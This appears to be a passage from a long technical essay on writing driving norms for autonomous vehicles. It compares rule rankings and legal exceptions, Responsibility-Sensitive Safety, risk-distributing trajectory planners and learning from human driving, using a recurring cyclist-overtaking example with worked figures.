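Similarly, in simulations in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, a controller that used only what the car could sense nearby stopped behind a parked vehicle because lane keeping ranked above the minimum speed. The researchers moved the parked vehicle slightly so that the car could get past. They noted that a rule about reaching the destination would have made moving it unnecessary, though such a rule would help only if it ranked above lane keeping.

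Censi and colleagues avoid this for stationary obstacles with a rule against blocked trajectories, which ranks above both clearance and lane keeping. In their planning experiment, the car always went round a stopped vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher. But this rule does not help in the running example, because a cyclist at 15 km/h does not block the lane.

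If some rules are left unranked, a regulator can fix the rankings that matter to it and let each maker decide the rest. The planner, however, has to choose one trajectory. Xiao and colleagues therefore require a total order over classes of rules, in which any two rules either share a class or have a definite ranking. In one of their examples, clearance from parked vehicles is at the top, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle class, and comfort is at the bottom. A trajectory that breaks only middle and lower rules ranks above one that breaks the clearance rule. Between two trajectories whose highest-ranked breaches are in the middle class, the one with the lower maximum violation score ranks higher, in this example 0.1 against 0.4.

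Rules in the same class need a common scale for their scores, and the choice of scale can change what the car does. Suppose the clearance and solid-line rules share a class above delay, and the car cannot wait. It can either squeeze past with 0.7 metres too little clearance or cross the line by 0.7 metres. Dividing the clearance shortfall by the required 1.5 metres gives squeezing past a score of 0.47. Dividing the distance over the line by the 3.5-metre width of the opposite lane gives crossing a score of 0.2, so the car crosses. If the developer instead treats one metre over the line as the worst possible breach, crossing scores 0.7 and the car squeezes past. Comparing scores from rival moral theories raised the same problem, but here the choice of scale can go unnoticed in a line of code.

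The method has worked at a modest scale. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They considered human safety the only fixed priority and thought public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the other rankings that concern safety and liability.

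They were less strict about numbers such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, which they suggest learning from data so that the car fits in with local driving. This is sensible for a parked van, but for a cyclist it would bring back the close passes that a car learns by imitating human drivers, and the collision rule ranked above the clearance rule would not be broken until someone got hurt.

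### Reordering the rules or writing the exception

One way to get the car moving again is to rank delay above the solid line, while keeping clearance above both. Crossing then wins. The other way is to keep the ranking and write the legal exception into the rule:

always (over the line → a legal exception applies, and crossing is both safe and necessary)

For the cyclist, the exception applies if the bicycle is moving at 16 km/h or less. Crossing then scores zero on the line rule as well as on clearance and delay, so the vehicle crosses without any change to the order of the rules. The two repairs produce the same result in the original scene but different results in others.

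| Scene | Delay ranked above the line | Exception written into the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at 15 km/h, oncoming car 200 m away | Cross | Cross |
| Cyclist at 15 km/h, oncoming car 100 m away | Cross, with 0.4 seconds to spare | Wait |
| Cyclist at 20 km/h, empty road | Cross | Wait |
| Tractor at 15 km/h, empty road | Cross | Wait |

Reordering the rules gives the wrong legal answer in the last three scenes. With the oncoming car 100 metres away, the collision rule scores zero because the cars do not touch. A separate rule on oncoming traffic would correct that, but the autonomous car would still cross the solid line illegally to save one second behind a tractor, because the solid-line rule would only break ties.

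Writing the exception is clearly better here, but it requires a complete list. Rule 129 permits crossing the line to turn into a side road or premises, or to pass a stationary vehicle, cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle. The 2016 regulations also permit crossing to avoid an accident, to follow the directions of a police officer or traffic officer, and when circumstances outside the driver's control require it. A developer who worked only from the Highway Code would miss these. The ranking would still let the car cross to avoid an accident, because avoiding a collision ranks above the rule against crossing the line. But the car would not cross when a police officer waved it across, unless the developer had added a rule about obeying police officers.

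Exceptions work best for cases that the law already recognises, and rankings for conflicts that nobody foresaw. Developers should be wary of changing how two rules are ranked to fix one scene, because the change affects every scene where those rules conflict.

Exceptions are also hard to encode because Rule 129 permits crossing but does not require it. A careful driver might wait if the road widens in 100 metres. In a rulebook, however, once an exception removes the violation, the options tie on that rule and the planner picks the one with less delay, so the car crosses whenever it is allowed to. Deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, can express the difference between "may" and "must", but the planner still needs a criterion for waiting. The developer could add a rule against overtaking for a trivial gain and rank it above delay.

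### Rules for after a breach

Suppose the car has started to pass at 15 km/h above the cyclist's speed, half a metre over the line, when a van pulls out of a driveway ahead. The road is no longer clear, so the exception no longer applies. The formula "always (over the line → exception applies)" is now false, and it stays false for the rest of the trip whatever the car does. A checker that reports only true or false therefore can't help the car choose what to do next.

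Philosophers call a norm for this situation a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies after someone has failed to do what they ought. Graded scores partly supply such a norm. If the line score increases with the time the car spends across the line, returning quickly keeps the score lower. Because clearance ranks higher, the car cannot return by forcing the cyclist into the kerb. It has to brake and drop back behind the bicycle or complete the pass, whichever keeps everyone safe.

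Censi and colleagues apply the same approach to collisions. They suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the human body, rather than scoring every such collision as one. Avoiding the collision still gives the lowest score, but if the car cannot avoid it, braking reduces the score. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h removes 44% of the car's kinetic energy.

Some duties arise only after a breach, and need formulas of their own. Metric temporal logic, which adds time limits, can state one for the line:

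always (over the line and not clear → back in lane within 3 seconds)

The three-second figure is invented, and an engineer would have to check that the car can return that fast without endangering the cyclist. The original violation must also keep its score. Otherwise, under the new rule, the planner could cross any line for up to three seconds without penalty.

A driver may also need such a rule because of someone else's action. Under Rule 168, a driver should drop back to restore the two-second gap if another car pulls into it. The driver has a new duty despite having done nothing wrong.

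### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a duty of care

The best-known formal rule for an unsafe gap comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. They argue that a car can guarantee, under stated assumptions, that it will not cause an accident, but not that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it.

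RSS formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so it cannot be drawn by mathematics alone.

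The rule for following another car assumes a specific worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

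Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the distance to 22.0 metres.

That choice matters morally. Suppose the developer assumes braking of 6 m/s², but worn tyres and a wet road allow only 4. In the worst case, the car hits the stationary vehicle ahead at about 44 km/h. Assuming 4 m/s² avoids this but requires a longer gap. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,700 with the shorter. The people in front share the risk of the shorter gap without having any say in it, while the longer gap reduces the road capacity available to other traffic.

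The Highway Code's two-second gap comes to 40 metres at this speed, almost exactly the result for 4 m/s². But the "safe rule" in Rule 126 is never to get closer than the overall stopping distance, which would be 65 metres for the same rear car. RSS would give the same distance if it assumed that the front car could stop instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the parameters, since the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

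When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than the assumed maximum. After that, it must brake at the assumed minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses RSS as a case study in formal verification, describes the same division between free driving at a safe distance and a prescribed manoeuvre once that distance is lost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the front car neither brakes harder than assumed nor reverses.

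*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares the rules to contracts. Each rule guarantees that the car acts responsibly, while the safety proof assumes that other vehicles do too. That assumption is reasonable for drivers who have passed a test, but much less so for a child on a bicycle. A developer therefore needs more cautious assumptions about people who cannot be expected to know the rules.

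RSS also offers a way to define "clear" in the cyclist scene. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, the safe distance is the space both need to respond and stop, and the car on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. If the overtaking car at 40 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 50 km/h brakes at 3 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before, they need about 62 metres between them, or 2.5 seconds at their combined speed. Starting the pass with the oncoming car 200 metres away leaves 110 metres, which is enough, but starting it at 100 metres leaves only 10.

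The four-second norm is stricter than RSS because a driver can avoid a collision and still be inconsiderate. RSS requires only that both cars could still stop, but under Rule 167 of the Highway Code, drivers should not overtake when they would force someone else to swerve or slow down. For the same reason, RSS does not replace the 1.5 metre gap for cyclists, who may find a pass at 0.8 metres frightening even if the car was never going to hit them.

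Basing safety on responsibility can also conflict with reducing harm. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s that could not avoid a collision when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's lane. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave it more distance to brake. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say this second ranking fully captures RSS. It protects people who have done nothing wrong from a car swerving into them, which is a serious moral consideration, but it also protects the maker from liability. A developer who adopts it should have to show that protecting those people is sufficient reason to do so, regardless of the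 maker's liability.

The main technical criticism is that the numbers are hard to establish. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a car can seldom determine how hard it can brake, because this depends on tyres, brake temperature, road surface, slope and bends. It has even less information about the car in front, whose owner may have fitted better brakes. Assuming the worst case everywhere would mean driving on flat, dry roads as if they were icy hills, and few people would want such a car.

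Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the front car starts slowing while the rear car is still responding, so the rear car would hit it before its own harder braking took effect. Their proposed correction requires about 1.9 metres.

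Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's parent company. The same paper responds to the problem of unknown conditions by dividing driving into narrow sets of conditions, each with its own limits on braking and friction, and proving safety separately within each set. Under the Highway Code's similar but cruder approach, drivers should at least double the two-second gap on wet roads and increase it up to tenfold on ice.

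This makes RSS far more practical, but the proof holds only if the car has identified the conditions correctly. A car that mistakes black ice for wet asphalt will keep a distance that is much too short for ice. Koopman and colleagues treat such mistakes probabilistically, and the car needs evidence from its sensors to keep their probability low.

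## Writing norms as limits on risk and its distribution

A rule such as "leave a cyclist 1.5 metres" limits danger only indirectly. It requires the same gap at 20 km/h as at 48 km/h, and it doesn't account for how the extra room affects the oncoming driver. A developer can instead write the norm in terms of risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause to a given person.

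Ordinary manoeuvres shift risk between people. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of an automated car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left protects the cyclist but makes it more likely that the car's occupants will be injured in a collision with the much heavier truck. Moving right does the opposite. Every position in the lane divides the risk between them, even if the developer never considered how to divide it. In the running example, crossing the centre line reduces the risk to the cyclist and increases it for the car's occupant and the oncoming driver.

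### Calculating a risk for each person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that calculates these risks and shares them out by stated principles, in line with the EU expert group's recommendations. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate many candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed, and calculate a risk for every road user on each of them.
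2. Sort the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the best level that contains any.
4. Follow the cheapest one for a single time step, then start again.

The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. For every tenth of a second, the network outputs a most likely position and a two-dimensional normal distribution around it. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the part of the distribution that falls on the space the car would occupy:

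p = ∬ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over the car's footprint

Harm is a number from 0 to 1. It stands for the probability that the collision would cause at least a serious injury, which in medical terms means level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. For person A in a collision with B, the planner first works out how abruptly A's speed would change, and then converts that into harm:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

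H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex.

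The mass term matters a great deal in a collision between a car and a bicycle. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist riding at 15 km/h in the same direction, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 24 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. In a head-on collision between two equally heavy cars travelling at 40 and 50 km/h, each car's speed changes by 45 km/h.

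A person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value that p × H reaches at any moment:

R = max over time of p × H

For example, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.2 gives a risk of 10 in 100,000. The planner uses the highest risk at any moment because adding up the risks from successive moments would count the same possible collision several times. As a side effect, driving close beside a cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than doing so for half a second.

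### Maximum acceptable risk

The planner may choose a trajectory whose risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, R_max, only if every alternative also exceeds it or is worse. In that case it selects by risk alone, without regard to comfort or travel time. The ceiling cannot be zero, because any movement in traffic carries some risk and a car with a zero ceiling would never set off.

Geisslinger demonstrated the risk ceiling on a rural road with a slow scooter ahead and heavy oncoming traffic. Without a ceiling, the car overtook. Its cost function balanced risk against speed, so the further the car fell below its target speed, the more risk the function allowed. With the ceiling, R_max, set at 1 in 10 million, the car stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking. The ceiling therefore works like the top rule in a rulebook, taking priority over the weighted sum of costs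 below it.

The planner in the demonstration looked two seconds ahead. Geisslinger notes that one second can be too short to assess overtaking. Two seconds may also be too short, since the pass in the running example takes 3.6 seconds. If the oncoming car starts 100 metres away, the two cars are still 50 metres apart after two seconds, so the planner would calculate hardly any head-on risk when the car pulled out.

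Someone also has to choose the risk ceiling. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt by comparing automated cars with other means of transport, and finds that lower ceilings reduce risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios. But a ceiling on each trajectory does not limit the total risk one person bears over time. If 1,000 cars a year pass the same cyclist at a risk of 1 in 10 million each, the cyclist's yearly risk from them is 1 in 10,000. A regulator would do better to start from an acceptable yearly risk and derive the ceiling from that.

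### Sharing the remaining risk

Among valid trajectories, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost has four parts, where n is the number of road users:

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n
- **Equality:** J_E = the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of people
- **The worst-off:** J_M = (the greatest harm H to anyone)^γ
- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i is at least 0 and less than 1

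The worst-off term does not include probability, so γ scales it down to keep it from outweighing the other terms. The number r_i measures how responsible person i is for the danger.

Geisslinger's thesis uses small examples to show that none of the first three principles is enough alone. Minimising total risk favours a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each of two people. Equality favours certain, maximal harm to both people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one. The worst-off principle favours certain harms of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other over a 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each, even though the first option has the higher total expected harm.

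The planner therefore combines them:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Geisslinger and colleagues gave the formula in this form in July 2022. A later version of their preprint has J_B in place of J_R at the end. This must be a mistake, because the total-risk term would then cancel itself out and responsibility would have no effect.

Even the correct form has a flaw. J_B is an average but J_R is a sum, so together these two terms multiply a person's risk by w_B(1/n − r_i). In a scene with three people, this factor turns negative once r_i exceeds one third, and the planner would gain by putting a careless cyclist in more danger. Geisslinger fixed this in the thesis by dividing J_R by n, which changes the factor to w_B(1 − r_i)/n and keeps it always positive.

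Averaging causes another problem, which the repair does not fix. If a cyclist, an occupant and an oncoming driver have risks that add up to 12, the average is 4. Adding 17 pedestrians on the far pavement who face no risk lowers the average to 0.6. The comparison between two passes stays the same, but the danger to the cyclist counts for far less against lost time. The car may therefore overtake on a busy street where it would have waited on an empty one.

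### The cyclist scene in numbers

The risks below are invented and given in units of 1 in 100,000. They are far too high for any real car, and both passes would exceed the ceiling from the scooter demonstration.

| Option | Occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Mean risk (J_B) | Mean difference (J_E) | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
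| Wide pass | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 5.33 |

The close pass has the lower total risk, because a wide pass reduces the cyclist's risk by 6 but raises the combined risk to the other two by 8. The wide pass distributes risk more equally, and it also scores better overall when equality and total risk have equal weight. The close pass scores better only if equality has less than an eighth of the weight of total risk.

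A risk ceiling can determine what the car does before it weighs the options. With R_max at 6, the close pass is invalid and the car passes wide. With R_max at 3, both passes are invalid and the car waits, provided the risk of waiting is below the ceiling.

Equal weights give a less attractive result when the planner can choose a third pass with risks of 5, 5 and 5. This pass makes the cyclist worse off than the wide pass does and helps nobody. Yet it has the lower cost, 5.0 against 5.33, because its perfect equality outweighs the added risk. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. In this scene, the planner avoids it only if equality has less than half the weight of total risk.

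Calculating the worst-off term requires harm values that the table does not contain. The term could well favour the close pass, because it counts the worst possible harm in full, however unlikely that harm is. This would happen if the planner models a head-on collision as possible only on the wide pass and scores it as more harmful than knocking down the cyclist.

### Results in simulation

In their first demonstration, in 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the automated car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users such as cyclists and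 pedestrians, were clearly lower under the ethical one. The planners differed less in the harm from simulated collisions, and total harm to people outside the car was similar.

In a thesis, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with survey-based weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all collisions. The figures for other road users equal the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable people.

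| Planner | Automated car | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Switching from the selfish planner to the combined one cut harm to vulnerable people by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the automated car, but harm to that car rose by only 0.51. Harm to other road users rose by 1.07, and these were mainly people in other vehicles, who had not chosen to ride in an automated car.

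The results also give little support for combining principles. Minimising total risk alone produced slightly less harm overall than the combined planner and nearly the same harm to vulnerable people. That may be because the harm model already scores collisions with cyclists as severe, so a planner that minimises only total risk still keeps away from cyclists.

CommonRoad is a hard but unrealistic test. Many of its scenes are deliberately critical, and the other road users follow fixed paths without reacting to the car, so some collisions happen that a real driver would have avoided. Geisslinger therefore left the responsibility term out of both evaluations, and its effect remains untested. He also found that the selfish and ethical planners choose such similar trajectories that the difference is hardly noticeable in a single scenario. A passenger or police officer could not tell a selfish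 car from a fair one by watching one trip, because the difference would show only in pooled data.

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a second total-risk term and a better prediction network. In 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16 and the share of completed scenarios rose from 70.7% to 78.0%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suspect that the weight on total risk was too high. Because they made both changes at once, their effects can't be separated. The original planner's total harm was 22.35 in their runs but 15.21 in Geisslinger's, which suggests that settings affect total harm more than the choice between the selfish and combined planners, whose results differed only slightly.

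The same way of measuring risk has since moved into training. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning on recorded traffic, with the aim to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected total risk cost ≤ η

where η is a limit set in advance. They report less risk than their baseline methods while maintaining driving performance. A limit on the expected total is weaker than R_max, because a policy can meet it and still take a large risk now and then. Li and Okhrin also predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by adding random noise to the paths these people actually took. A car in traffic does not know those paths, so its risk estimates for cyclists would probably be worse.

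In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, announced road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). But the evaluations in Geisslinger's thesis, accepted in April 2024, are still simulations.

### Risk from other people's perspectives

A driver may be startled when an automated car overtakes through their blind spot, because they don't know that its planned path leaves enough room. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should therefore estimate the risk from each road user's perspective as well as from its own.

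They wrote a planner that can minimise any of three costs. The egoistic cost J_e uses the risk from the car's perspective, which depends on how uncertain the car is about the others' movements. The altruistic cost J_a uses the risk from the others' perspectives, which depends on how uncertain they are about the car's. The collective cost is the average of the two:

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the planner in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 from recorded highway traffic in the US. Risk estimated from other road users' perspectives generally differed from the car's own estimate. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain they were, and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The purely altruistic planner did worst overall, because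 it greatly increased the car's risk without consistently helping the others much more than the collective one.

The behaviour changed in sensible ways. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went first, while the collective car let another vehicle pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they could not.

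The percentages are less reliable than the idea behind them. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because models of how people predict an automated car's behaviour barely exist yet. Some difference between the perspectives follows from that choice. They also scored the planners on estimated risk, which the planners were minimising, rather than on collisions. Because the other vehicles did not react, the simulation could not show whether surprising people less keeps them from braking or swerving suddenly.

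They also go too far in claiming that the 2022 planner accounts for no asymmetry between road users. Its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values in the same collision. However, it doesn't account for the other person's uncertainty. This matters in the running example because a cyclist who has not noticed the car behind may move out to avoid a pothole just as the car starts to pass. A planner that accounted for this uncertainty would have a reason to wait until the cyclist has looked round, or to pass more slowly and leave more room.

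### Who sets the weights

In 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the ceiling open and called for a social consensus on them. To find weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions about two imaginary people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second no risk. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is the same, so choosing B shows that someone cares more about equality, while choosing A shows that they care more about avoiding the greatest harm.

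The weights in the thesis come from averaging 247 usable responses. The answers of 81% of participants fitted some combination of the three principles without contradiction, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the model describes reasonably well how these people think. But they disagreed widely about the weights, and about 80% of them were men, mostly in their twenties and mostly German. An average of their views is a useful starting point, but not a mandate to set risks for everyone on the road, including people over 40, whom the survey barely reached.

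The survey also left out the trade-off between risk and speed, the one that matters most in everyday driving. Participants only weighed one person's risk against another's. Geisslinger set the planner's weights for risk and speed by experiment, and these weights determine how long the car follows a cyclist before it makes a riskier pass.

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects that the planner uses some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. The first objection is reasonable for the worst-off principle, which comes from John Rawls. He proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are a lasting group. In traffic, the person facing the greatest possible harm changes from one second to the next. The second objection is weaker, because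 weighing principles makes sense only if they sometimes conflict.

Paulo and Kirchmair have since argued, in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, that the public has to make such decisions. For the weights, this is more convincing than Geisslinger and colleagues' suggestion that individual users might choose their own. A passenger who turned down the weight on equality would move risk onto cyclists who had no say. Like other decisions about sharing risk between groups, the choice of weights and ceiling belongs with the regulator. The regulator should see the effects of that choice in concrete scenes, since hardly anyone can judge an equality weight of 0.12 in the abstract.

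### Whether careless people should count for less

The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach, and a road user who could be hit only outside their area is responsible for the collision. The second is bringing a heavy vehicle into traffic, which gives drivers a small amount of responsibility. The third is approaching from behind, which makes a driver responsible for not hitting the vehicle in front.

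There are two main arguments for counting responsibility. First, it seems unfair to endanger an uninvolved driver to protect someone who created the danger, and the German ethics commission took a similar view. Second, Geisslinger and colleagues argue that pedestrians might otherwise step in front of automated cars on purpose, knowing the cars will stop.

The responsibility term can change which pass the car chooses. Suppose a cyclist is on a road where bicycles are banned, and r is 0.5. The cyclist's risk then counts half in the total, which gives an average of 2.33 for the close pass and 4.0 for the wide one. With the survey weights for total risk and equality, and without the worst-off term, the close pass has a cost of 1.96 and the wide pass 2.20, so the car passes close. Without the responsibility term, the costs were 2.84 and 2.55, so the car would have passed wide if bicycles were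 allowed on the road.

That is a harsh response to a minor offence, and the car cannot detect why the offence happened. The cyclist may be a child or may have followed a confusing sign. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. The deterrence argument is also weak, since people cannot respond to a penalty hidden in a cost function. In a much narrower, defensible version, responsibility could decide between options only when protecting the careless person would put someone uninvolved above the maximum acceptable risk, and it would never apply to children.

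### How errors in the harm model carry over

An error in estimated harm can change who bears the risk, even if everyone agrees on the weights. If the model underestimates the cyclist's harm by half, the cyclist's calculated risk falls to 5 on the close pass and 2 on the wide one. With equal weights, the weighted total is then 5.0 for the close pass and 6.0 for the wide one, so the car passes close. A ceiling of 6 no longer rules out the close pass, although the cyclist's true risk is still 10.

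Such errors can come from the crash data. The US reports made a crash into the driver's side look worse than the same crash into the passenger's side because the passenger seat is often empty. A planner using the raw figures would have been biased toward hitting cars on the passenger's side. Geisslinger and colleagues noticed this and made the two sides equal, but a similar bias that went unnoticed would affect the car's choices just as much. The car also has no data on how many people are in another vehicle or what safety equipment that vehicle has.

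The collision probabilities are no more certain. They cover only errors in predicting other people's movements, not errors in detecting those people or in controlling the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence, especially for the first moments of a prediction. They replaced those predictions with a simpler model's. Overconfidence can make the calculated probability of a collision too low, allowing a risky pass to fall below the ceiling.

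In Geisslinger's simulations, the automated car had the lowest calculated risks of any group but suffered the most actual harm, largely because it also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road. Developers can look for such mismatches by comparing predicted with actual harm for each group of road users. They can also rerun close decisions with the harm values doubled and halved to see which ones change. A fixed minimum clearance is worth keeping even in a planner that calculates risk, because it depends on neither the harm model nor the predicted probabilities.

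## Learning norms from human driving and human judgment

A developer can have the system learn norms from people instead of choosing a minimum clearance or a weight for equality. The system can copy how people drive, infer the goals behind their driving, or train on their judgments about which of two manoeuvres was better. Driving data is plentiful but includes a lot of bad driving. Judgments come closer to what people think is right, but they are scarcer and depend heavily on who gives them.

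### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation, also called behavioural cloning, treats driving as a prediction task. Each recorded moment i supplies an observation o_i and the action a_i that the driver took. Training adjusts the policy π to

minimise Σ error(π(o_i), a_i)

which is a simple case of the definition in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021). Nothing in the formula depends on whether a_i was lawful or considerate. Suppose ten recorded drivers overtake the cyclist in the running example, six of them leaving 0.8 metres and four crossing the line to leave 1.5. A network that minimises squared error learns the average, 1.08 metres, which none of the drivers chose. A network that learns the most common action passes at 0.8 metres. Both fall short of the Highway Code's 1.5.

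Imitation works well for ordinary driving. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) reports that imitation models have started to outperform rule-based planners on nuPlan, a benchmark of real recorded driving. It also warns that a model may pick up cues that accompany good driving without causing it. For example, drivers often pull out round a cyclist just after the car in front has done so. A network could learn to follow that car instead of checking that the road is clear, and the mistake would go unnoticed until the car in front pulled out when it was unsafe.

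Imitation is weakest where many traffic rules matter most, because drivers spend little of their time braking for lights or stop lines. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm tried two remedies. They gave rare braking and pulling-away examples up to 15 times the normal weight in training. If such examples made up 2% of the data, the full weight would raise their share of the training signal to about 23%. They also trained the network to report the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. On recorded drives, the predicted path overshot the stop line at a red light less often (6.8%, down from 7.3%), but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

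That is a small gain, and the extra false stops inconvenience everyone behind. The weighting also does not distinguish lawful stops from unlawful ones. One of its triggers is a drop in speed of more than 30%, and both a driver who stops at a stop sign and one who rolls past it at walking pace meet that condition.

### Inferring what drivers want

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the goals behind the driving. It looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well under it. Learning goals is attractive because they may carry over to roads where no recorded action fits.

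In a common version, drivers usually choose the option with the higher reward R, but not always:

P(pass) / P(wait) = e^(R(pass) − R(wait))

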